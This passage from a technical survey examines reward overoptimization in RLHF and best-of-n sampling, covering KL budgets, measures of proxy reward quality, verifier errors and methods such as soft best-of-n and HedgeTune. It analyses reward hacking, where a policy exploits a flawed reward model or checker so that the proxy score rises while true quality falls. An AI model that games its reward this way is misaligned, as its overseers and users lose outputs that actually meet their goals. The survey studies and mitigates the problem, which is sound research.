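M_batch is the chosen responses' average lead in implicit reward over the rejected ones, M_0 is its running average, and c sets the strength of the adjustment. With λ_0 = 0.1 and c = 0.6, a batch whose lead is one point above average gets λ = 0.16, and a batch whose lead is one point below gets λ = 0.04. The method also drops a fifth of each batch, mostly comparisons with unusual leads. The win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter policy was 51.5% with ordinary DPO, 55.2% with the adjustment alone, 53.4% with the filter alone and 57.1% with both.

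Wu and colleagues tried setting λ separately for each comparison in mixtures of the two kinds of pairs, and it did worse than a fixed λ. If each comparison had its own best λ, setting them separately should have done better.

| Share of high-gap pairs | Fixed λ | λ set per comparison | λ set per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50.17% | 49.18% | 57.68% |
| 40% | 29.15% | 16.82% | 34.92% |

They attribute the failure to outliers, which receive extreme values of λ. But averaging over a random batch of 64 comparisons also removes most of the information about quality, because the average lead varies only an eighth as much as individual leads. It is hard to see why using the average would help so much if the benefit came from matching λ to quality.

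Wu and colleagues also found that the policy improved when they removed the fifth of comparisons with the largest training gradients, which had the smallest leads. They suspect that many of these were mislabeled. A small lead can therefore mark either an informative comparison or a mislabeled one, and the formula lowers λ for both, so the lead is a doubtful measure of quality.

Later work has returned to setting λ for each preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) criticizes Wu and colleagues for arguing that each pair should determine its own λ but not implementing this. Its method checks how the policy's preference within each pair would change if λ were slightly higher or lower.

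*MixDPO* (2026) instead treats λ as the strength of people's preferences, which varies across the population, so it replaces the single value with a probability distribution. The DPO formula permits this reading because λ multiplies the difference in s, as a measure of how decisively people choose would. A change in the best λ could then reflect a better model of how people choose, even if the best distance from the reference policy stayed the same.

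## Which measure of proxy quality predicts the peak

To match a KL budget to the quality of a reward model, a developer has to measure that quality before training the policy. So far, a better proxy has usually meant one with more parameters, more comparisons or more ensemble members. Researchers have also tested more direct measures, but mostly for how well they predict the gold reward after optimization. Few of these tests recorded the K at which the gold reward peaked.

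The most common measure is accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the proxy gives the preferred response the higher score. Validation loss, which also takes confidence into account, is the average of −log P, where P is the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to the actual choice. Ranking a pair wrongly by one point gives a loss of 1.3, and by five points a loss of 5.0. The correlation ρ, used in earlier sections, compares the proxy's scores with gold scores. Reward variance is the variance of the proxy's scores across a policy's responses to the same prompt, and it can be measured without gold scores. Robustness is how well the proxy still tracks the gold reward on responses that optimization has selected.

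### Equal accuracy, different peaks

Suppose a prompt has 100 equally likely responses with gold rewards of 1 to 100, and two proxies also score them from 1 to 100. The overrating proxy ranks the worst response first, and the underrating proxy ranks the best response last. Both put the other 99 in the right order.

Each proxy ranks 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrongly, so both have an accuracy of 98%. The two rankings are mirror images, so the proxies also have the same correlation with the gold reward (0.94), the same reward variance and the same validation loss. The table shows the average gold reward under best-of-n.

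| n | K (nats) | Overrating proxy | Underrating proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 9 | 1.3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |
| 30 | 2.4 | 72.2 | 96.2 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 37.0 | 98.4 |

The gold reward peaks at n = 9 and then collapses with the overrating proxy, but never falls with the underrating one. The two columns agree at n = 2 because choosing the better of two responses is best-of-2 sampling. Accuracy on pairs from the reference policy therefore measures a proxy's quality at a KL divergence of about 0.2 nats. A peak at 10 nats depends on responses that almost never appear in such pairs.

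### Tests of validation loss and accuracy

Gao and colleagues expected two reward models with equal validation loss to be equally robust, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. They plotted validation loss against the gold reward of best-of-1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. Even a perfect match in that plot would not show that the peaks coincide. Under their best-of-n formula, a curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 and a curve with α = 0.76 and β = 0.1 both give a gold gain of about 1.25 at n = 1,000, but the first peaks at about 6 nats and the second at about 14.

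In the 2024 study of direct preference methods, the accuracy of the implicit reward had almost no relationship to the win rate among policies of the same size.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested accuracy under more controlled conditions. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 proxy-gold pairs. For each pair, they measured the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. Accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty.

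They also worked out what accuracy would imply if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. They solved the equation numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

An accuracy of 75%, for example, corresponds to a correlation of 0.71. This kind of noise never makes the gold reward fall, whatever the accuracy. The actual reward models did not follow the formula closely. When the gold standard was the model trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly fell as n grew. When the gold standard was a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, the gold reward fell with nearly every proxy. Some combinations had similar accuracy but very different curves, which is direct evidence that accuracy does not determine the peak.

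How well accuracy predicted results depended on the test pairs. For best-of-n, it predicted them best when the pairs compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which moves the policy farther, it did so when the pairs compared excellent responses with middling ones. A test is more useful when it covers the responses that the optimized policy will produce.

Wen and colleagues also tried expected calibration error, which compares a reward model's confidence with how often it is right. Its rank correlation with the results was only 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument that a calibrated proxy cannot be overoptimized on average, because that argument requires the expected score to be right for every response, including very rare ones. Calibration error is an average over ordinary test pairs.

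### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Reinforcement learning compares the scores of responses that the policy samples. If the scores are nearly equal, the policy has little to learn from, even when their order is correct. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed for any given gain grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for every response, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can be fast if it scores one good response far above the rest.

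In the main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy was trained with several reward models, and a stronger reward model served as the gold standard. Five of the proxies differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth ranked every response exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows three of the first five proxies, the sixth, and the gold model, all adjusted to a common scale.

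| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Flattened gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on other models' responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlations are due in large part to the flattened model, which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy does harm. In the first couple of passes, one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster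 than training on the gold model did. With longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could decline.

Reward variance affects how fast a policy learns, but it does not determine where the gold reward peaks. The flattened model has the lowest variance in the table, yet best-of-n selects the same responses with it as with the gold model, so the gold reward never falls. Doubling every score of a flawed proxy quadruples its variance but does not change K*.

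Variance does affect where a run with a given λ ends. In the earlier Gaussian example, the run ends at a KL of σ²/(2λ²), which is proportional to the variance. At the same λ, a run would therefore end at a KL 5.7 times as large with a reward model whose variance is 0.630 as with one whose variance is 0.111. Developers who use a single λ to compare reward models with different variances are comparing them at different KL budgets.

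The two rationales for limiting KL also lead to different decisions about a slow but accurate proxy. A developer who wants to limit the number of training steps may stop early with the flattened model, because each step gains little, but one who limits KL only out of distrust has no reason to stop. Razin and colleagues found that more accurate reward models usually reached a given gold reward at a lower K, so accuracy does seem to help predict the gain per nat.

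Reward variance also depends on the policy. A second experiment trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. The least accurate reward model had the highest reward variance for every policy and raised the proxy reward most, but not the gold reward.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 policies to answer ambiguous factual questions, using reward models saved at different points in training. Separate reward models then judged the answers.

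| Task | Accuracy of the proxies | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The judges were hardly more accurate than the best proxies, so their scores could not reliably show whether a policy trained on the best proxy was really worse. The runs also stopped once K passed a threshold, which limits what they can show about a peak. The policies' K followed no consistent pattern either. With the smallest policy, the best-performing reward model gave a lower average K for relevance than the most accurate reward model did, but a higher average K for factuality and completeness.

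Chen and colleagues attribute the paradox to overfitting. Slow learning from a low-variance reward model could produce the same result. They report how rewards varied over training but not across responses to the same prompt, so their results don't rule this out. Their evidence comes from one dataset and one reward-model architecture, and is too weak to justify choosing a less accurate reward model.

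### Benchmark scores and results after optimization

Public benchmarks rank reward models by accuracy on fixed sets of responses. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) compared such scores with human judgments of policies trained with the reward models. Nine reward models each scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-ranked one, then used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies.

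Accuracy on human preferences predicted the votes best. The correlation reached 0.80 when the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average, presumably because a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, correlated negatively with the votes. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated of the nine policies. That policy scored 1,172 points, compared with 1,178 for the untrained model and 1,216 for the best policy.

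Frick and colleagues also drew best-of-n curves up to n = 32, a KL of 2.5 nats, using answers that a program could check. On a set of coding problems, the score peaked and began to fall within this range for many of the reward models. A single KL budget can therefore be too large for one kind of prompt and too small for another. The highest and final scores on these curves predicted the votes less well than accuracy did, but DPO on a fixed dataset may not exploit a reward model as much as PPO would.

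*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer benchmark, predicts best-of-n results well. In most of its tests, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 results on a range of tasks, though best-of-16 uses only 1.8 nats of KL.

For PPO, the score was much less informative. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60, as long as they suited the policy. Some reward models with high scores did much worse because they were built from a different line of models than the policy or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, which shows the height of the peak but not its location or any decline after it.

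### Measuring overoptimization directly

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, define a measure of robustness from the best-of-n curves themselves:

γ = (area between the proxy and gold curves) / (area under the gold curve).

Both curves are fits of the 2022 best-of-n formula, with n up to 1,024. A γ of zero means the proxy matches the gold reward throughout. For 14 reward models on competition mathematics, with correct answers as the gold standard, γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO.

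Calculating γ takes more than 500,000 scored responses per reward model, so the researchers looked for small test sets that could predict it. The table shows four of their 16 designs. The proxy passes a test only if every correct response outscores every wrong one.

| Correct responses | Wrong responses | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| 1, written by a person | 1, from GPT-4 before RLHF | 0.03 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, from a random model | 0.82 |
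| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, from random models | 0.94 |
| 3, from random models | 3, from random models | 0.94 |

RewardBench used the first design for mathematics. Its human-written solutions were much shorter than the wrong ones, so a reward model could pass by preferring short answers. Designs with several responses from different models nearly reproduced γ.

The benchmark designs that best predicted γ were not the best predictors of PPO results. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO, while another design reached 0.83 for PPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to Goodhart's law and advise against designing benchmarks only to match γ. With only 14 reward models, however, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

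Even γ does not predict where the gold reward peaks. A Gaussian proxy with a correlation of 0.5 has a γ of 1, because the proxy reward rises twice as fast as the gold reward, but the gold reward never falls. Suppose a second proxy has the same early slope as the gold reward, and the gold curve has α = 1 and β = 0.25. Over the same range, γ is only 0.68, yet the gold reward peaks at 4 nats. A developer who used γ to choose a KL budget would give the second proxy a larger budget than the first, although it needs a smaller one.

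### Setting a budget in advance

None of the single-number measures can set a KL budget before training. Accuracy on varied, difficult pairs helps reject poor reward models, and reward variance helps convert a chosen budget into a value of λ, but neither predicts where the gold reward will start to fall.

The most useful measurement is how the gold score changes with n in best-of-n sampling. A developer can sample a large batch of responses per prompt, select the responses the proxy scores highest at several values of n, and have people or a checking program judge them. Fitting the 2022 best-of-n formula to these judgments gives an estimate of K* without training a policy. If the gold score is still rising at n = 1,000, the developer learns mainly that the best-of-n peak lies beyond 5.9 nats, because any estimate of its exact location is an extrapolation.

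This K* can't serve directly as a budget for reinforcement learning, where a nat represents less optimization. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning look more alike in terms of proxy reward, so a developer could instead stop reinforcement learning when the average proxy reward reaches its level at the best-of-n peak. The 2022 curves suggest that this would be somewhat too early. The developer would also need to repeat the measurement for each new policy and each important kind of prompt.

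## Sampling studies that separate computation from proxy error

In best-of-n sampling, computation is proportional to n, but KL divergence grows only with log n. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 multiplies the computation by 100 but raises the KL divergence only from 3.6 to 8.2 nats. A penalty of 0.001 per draw would therefore rise from 0.1 to 10 in total, while a penalty of 0.05 per nat would rise from 0.18 to 0.41. A developer who stops at 100 draws to limit computation would draw many more samples if each took much less computation, but one who stops there because the proxy becomes unreliable at 3.6 nats would still stop at 100.

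A developer can also hold the computation fixed and change K, for example by drawing 10,000 responses and returning one at random from the 100 with the highest proxy rewards, instead of the one with the highest. This lowers K from 8.2 nats to about 4.6. A third option is to keep the draws and replace the proxy with an exact check of the answer. Studies of repeated sampling have made all of these comparisons, often without mentioning KL.

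### Fallible verifiers and exact checkers

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found overoptimization in best-of-n a year before Gao and colleagues published their curves. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve grade-school problems and sampled 100 solutions to each training problem. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution reached the right final answer. For each test problem, they sampled many solutions and returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6-billion-parameter models, the share of problems solved rose until about 400 samples per problem, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

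In this experiment, the verifier's errors set a stopping point at 400 samples, or 5.0 nats by the best-of-n formula. Cobbe and colleagues generally used only 100 samples, or 3.6 nats, because that gave most of the benefit for a modest amount of computation.

An exact checker eliminates proxy error, so the only remaining constraint is the computation spent on sampling. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is right. This is the success rate a developer would get with an exact checker. Coverage kept rising with more samples on all five of their mathematics and programming tasks, four of which they tested with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On competitive programming, the coverage of a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000.

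"Large Language Monkeys: Scaling Inference Compute with Repeated Sampling" compared exact and imperfect ways of selecting an answer from the same samples. On problems from the MATH dataset, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. When the answer was chosen by majority vote or with a reward model, the largest gain in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Computation can't explain this difference, because every method used the same samples. The imperfect methods leveled off rather than declining, so an imperfect proxy can waste computation without making the answers worse.

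In their software experiment, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of real GitHub issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If we treat coverage as linear in log n, the nth attempt adds about 7.3/n percentage points. Each attempt cost $0.0072, so if all the attempts run at once, the best n is about 10 when a fixed issue is worth $1 and about 100 when it is worth $10. Doubling the price of an attempt halves the best n, as the computation-cost rationale predicts.

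Few checkers are exact. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the GitHub issues had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. Checking the final answer also counts lucky guesses as correct, which presumably helped a 160-million-parameter Pythia model raise its coverage on MATH from 0.27% to 57%.

### Checkers that accept some wrong answers

Suppose that 10% of a model's answers to a problem are right, and that the checker accepts all of these and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 100 right and 45 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right about 69% of the time. It takes about seven draws on average to get an accepted answer. Allowing more draws makes it more likely that some answer will pass, but it can't raise the 69%. K also has a ceiling of 1.9 nats (−log 0.145), because the policy that returns the first accepted answer is the reference policy restricted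 to accepted answers, however many draws the developer allows.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for computer programs. They used the unit tests from two coding benchmarks as the checker and much more extensive tests as the gold standard. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the unit tests but fail the extensive ones. For several models, the accepted programs were right less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no number of samples could close the gap.

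In the example above, however, the chance of returning a right answer keeps rising toward its 69% ceiling and never falls. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, each attempt has an expected value of 0.1 − 0.045c, whether it is the first or the hundredth. The best number of attempts is therefore unlimited if c is below 2.2 and zero if c is above it.

The best number of attempts can fall between these extremes only if the problems vary in difficulty. Easy problems get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so those that remain are mostly hard, and on these the checker may accept more wrong answers than right ones. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this using values measured for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They treat 58% of problems as easy, with 87% of answers right, and the rest as hard, with 13% right. The checker accepts every right answer and a quarter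 of the wrong ones. The table gives the results with no penalty for additional attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Net value if a wrong answer costs 0.5 | Costs 1 | Costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.15 |

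The best limit is two attempts if a wrong answer loses as much value as a right one gains, and one attempt if it loses twice as much.

Their experiments agree with the model. When sampling carried no penalty and a wrong program carried a penalty of four times the value of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models. For some combinations of model and penalty, the best limit was zero. Some other models had much higher best limits, especially when the penalty for wrong programs was small, because their rate of wrong acceptances grew slowly. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this slow growth.

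These limits depend on how the gold reward scores a wrong answer, not on computation. If a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer, another attempt never hurts.

The price of sampling can produce the same limit even when the checker is perfect. With the same mix of problems and a price of 0.2 per attempt, the best limit is again two attempts. At 0.1 per attempt the limit disappears, because even a hard problem has a 13% chance of success on each attempt. So a developer who finds it best to stop after two attempts can't tell from that alone whether they need cheaper sampling or better tests.

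### The best n for a given reward error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derive how the best n depends on the quality of a graded proxy. As in the analysis of χPO, ε² is the proxy's average squared error under the reference policy, and C is large when that policy rarely produces the responses that a better policy would give. If rewards lie between 0 and R, then once n is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

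R · C · log(R/ε) / n + ε√n,

apart from constant factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The average squared error can therefore grow up to n times, and the typical error up to √n times.

The sum is smallest when n is proportional to

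(R · C · log(R/ε) / ε)^(2/3).

Ignoring the logarithm, a tenfold reduction in error multiplies the best n by 4.6, which adds about 1.5 nats to the KL budget. With a perfect proxy, there is no finite best n. The best n therefore tracks proxy quality as the proxy-reliability rationale predicts, and the theorem includes no penalty for computation. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow with √n for some problems, so the second term is not just an artifact of the proof.

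In best-of-n, n controls both how widely the developer searches and how strongly the proxy's errors affect the choice. Huang and colleagues show that this makes the method suboptimal. If ε is the proxy's error, the guaranteed loss shrinks only like ε^(2/3) even with the best n, while the best possible method achieves ε.

*Best-of-n* looks better when the goal is to win comparisons. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) point out that people usually judge open-ended answers by comparing them, so the average reward may have little meaning. Block is an author of both papers. They measure success by how often the selected response beats a random one from the reference policy, and the proxy's error, e, by the share of pairs it ranks wrongly. By this standard, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.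 If the better policy has a limited χ² divergence from the reference policy, the best n grows roughly like 1/√e.

A large n is still risky, because the bound on the loss contains a term that grows at least as fast as n · e. The overrating proxy in the previous section ranked only 2% of pairs wrongly, but the gold reward had fallen below its starting value by n = 100. These bounds describe the worst case, though. For a proxy with 75% accuracy, they guarantee nothing beyond about four draws, but many such proxies keep improving the gold reward far past that point.

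### Estimating the hacking threshold

A developer needs the peak for a particular proxy, not a worst case. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call it the hacking threshold and give a condition for finding it. Let u be a response's proxy rank, from 0 to 1, among the reference policy's responses, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that rank. The threshold is the n at which

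∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive for ranks above e^(−1/n) and negative for ranks below it. At n = 100, this cutoff separates about the top 1% from the rest. Increasing n slightly shifts probability from ranks below the cutoff to ranks above it. At the threshold value of n, this shift no longer changes the average gold reward.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, needs only a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores. It converts the proxy scores to ranks, estimates the integral from the data and searches for the n that makes it zero. The gold scores can come from an expensive judge, because the developer needs them only once. But the estimate depends on the top-ranked responses. The top 1% of a sample of 1,000 is only ten responses, so an estimated threshold of several hundred draws would depend on very few gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues had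 12,600 scored responses for each prompt in their main experiment.

They also state a theorem that the gold reward can change direction at most once as n grows, whatever the gold reward is. The theorem holds if g(u) itself changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose that, ranked by proxy, the bottom 90% of responses are all wrong, the next 9% are all right, the next 0.9% are all wrong, and the top 0.1% are all right. Best-of-n then returns a right answer 9.1% of the time at n = 1, 73% at n = 25, 30% at n = 250 and 99% at n = 5,000. In cases like this the condition can have several solutions, and a developer should look at the whole curve before trusting any of them.

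### More draws without harder selection

A developer can also avoid the peak by drawing many responses but limiting how strongly the proxy influences the choice. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random from the top 1/M of the draws, as ranked by the proxy. The KL divergence of this policy approaches log M as the number of draws grows, and their bound on the loss never gets worse with more draws. With M = 100, the KL divergence is about 4.6 nats for either 10,000 or a million draws.

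Soft best-of-n picks one of n responses with probability proportional to e^(r/λ). As n grows, it approaches the optimal policy under a KL penalty of λ, so K again has a ceiling. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing a random number of responses from a Poisson distribution and keeping the best. For uniformly distributed rewards, the KL of this method is within 0.007 nats of that of the optimal policy with the same average proxy reward.

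One test used a proxy that agreed exactly with the gold reward except on the top 5% of responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. From about 50 draws onward, soft selection with the best λ gave roughly 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n. With trained reward models, soft selection reached the peak gold reward and avoided the later decline. A few proxies were so bad that it was best to ignore them and use the reference policy.

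Huang and colleagues propose inference-time pessimism, which uses a χ² penalty instead. It gives each response with reward r a weight of (r − t)/λ, or zero if r is below a cutoff t, and then uses rejection sampling. With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, this takes on the order of 10 draws. Rejection sampling under a KL penalty of the same strength can take about 22,000, so the choice of penalty affects the number of draws as well as the protection against errors.

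They compared it with ordinary best-of-n, using 8,192 draws for each (a KL of 8.0 nats for best-of-n). The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the reference policy, a small Phi-3 model, on two mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
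| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With the weakest reward model, ordinary best-of-n gave worse GSM8K answers than the reference policy, and the pessimistic method prevented this. The other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned λ but kept n at 8,192. Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n mostly did better in these experiments when n was well chosen.

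Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that such methods penalize every unusual response, including the good ones. They subtract a separate penalty from each response's score, equal to the prediction error of a small network that learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. This error should be large for unfamiliar text. They trained the network only on GSM8K problems. The next table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the OASST reward model, first at the best n and then at n = 512.

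| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every benchmark. But choosing the most typical response without using the reward model did better than using the reward model alone on all three, and it also beat combining the two methods on two of the benchmarks. For those tasks, the results suggest more strongly that this reward model was a poor proxy to begin with than that pessimism repaired it.

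### The same search with a perfect and a flawed verifier

Khalaf and colleagues controlled the proxy's error in one of their tests by building an artificial proxy. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) also controlled it, comparing flawed verifiers with a perfect one for a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The model proposed n short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted the outcome of each and scored it for progress and safety. The perfect verifier used an accurate simulator, while the flawed ones misjudged where objects were or how strongly the arm would respond.

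Across 60 simulated tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 49.8% with the perfect verifier and to 47.0% with the flawed ones. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 4.5% with the perfect verifier and to 9.1% with the flawed ones. More computation therefore still helped on average with a flawed verifier, but the gain in safe completion was about half as large, and most of the reduction in violations was lost.

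On some tasks, more search made results worse. When a robot had to hand over a can of soda and the simulator misjudged object positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues chose such cases because they showed the effect clearly, and each result is based on only ten runs.

In a further test, Khattar and colleagues saved a fixed set of 75 candidate movements at each decision and chose among only the first n, rejecting any that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe decisions still rose from 95 at n = 5 to 161 at n = 75. A larger search finds more movements that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule based on the simulator's own predictions can remove them.

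Soft best-of-n modestly improved safe completion at 75 candidates. With the best setting for each type of error, the rate rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm responded too weakly, from 47.8% to 52.2% when it responded too strongly, and from 44.5% to 45.8% when object positions were wrong. The number of candidates did not change, so these gains came from relying less on the highest score.

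### Whether price or proxy error sets the limit

We can add a price to the bound from Huang and colleagues to see which limit matters in a given case. Set the numerator of the first term to 10 and charge 0.001 per draw, so that the quantity to minimize is

10/n + ε√n + 0.001n.

These numbers are invented, and the formula is a worst-case bound rather than a forecast. The table gives the best n and K with and without the compute penalty.

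| Proxy error ε | Best n, free draws | K (nats) | Best n, 0.001 per draw | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 2.6 | 32 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 159 | 4.1 | 80 | 3.4 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 5.6 | 98 | 3.6 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | 100 | 3.6 |

The best KL budget tracks the quality of the proxy only until the price of samples becomes the main constraint. With the worst proxy, that price hardly affects the best budget, and the developer should spend money on a better reward model instead of more samples. With the best proxies, the price almost entirely determines the budget. Reducing the proxy's error from 0.01 to 0.001 adds 1.5 nats to the best budget when samples are free, but only 0.2 nats when they are not.

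Developers with proof checkers or thorough test suites are near the bottom of the table, where reducing the computation per sample justifies drawing more samples. Those with weak reward models are near the top. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier was in between, since they stopped at 100 samples to save computation but could have drawn about 400 before accuracy fell. If each sample had taken a tenth of the computation, the verifier's errors might well have limited the number of samples before computation did.

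## Human judges and the KL settings of large training runs

Most of the curves so far used a larger model or a checking program for the gold reward. Two years before Gao and colleagues drew their curves, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts and varied λ to produce policies at distances of up to about 250 nats. Labelers compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own.

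As the KL distance grew, the share of summaries that labelers preferred rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted steady improvement. At the largest distances, the reward model's preferences were opposite to the labelers'. Computation cannot explain the fall, because the labelers judged only the summaries. But every policy on this curve optimized the same reward model, so the curve doesn't show whether a better reward model would have moved the peak.

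To test robustness, Bai and colleagues, in Anthropic's 2022 study of a helpful and harmless assistant, split the human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. The two scores agreed early in training and diverged later, and larger reward models stayed in agreement for longer. This fits the proxy-reliability rationale, although the second model would miss any mistake that both models learned from their data.

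They also found that the proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to √K. Their explanation, which does not require Gaussian rewards, is that a small change in the policy's weights shifts the reward in proportion to the size of the change and K in proportion to the square of that size, so the reward shifts in proportion to √K.

Bai and colleagues set λ to only 0.001 and suspected that the penalty was unnecessary. K usually stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A lead of 0.1 points would raise a response's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 52.5%. Their reward model was learned and imperfect, so a tiny λ in a large training run does not by itself show that the developers had a reliable reward.

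### Why reasoning recipes dropped the penalty

Since 2025, many developers have trained models to reason with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Several well-known RLVR recipes leave out the KL penalty, for different reasons.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Dr. GRPO method, argues that the KL penalty can be removed because a rule that checks answers stays accurate however far the policy moves. This fits the proxy-reliability rationale. The paper also mentions that removing the penalty saves memory and computation.

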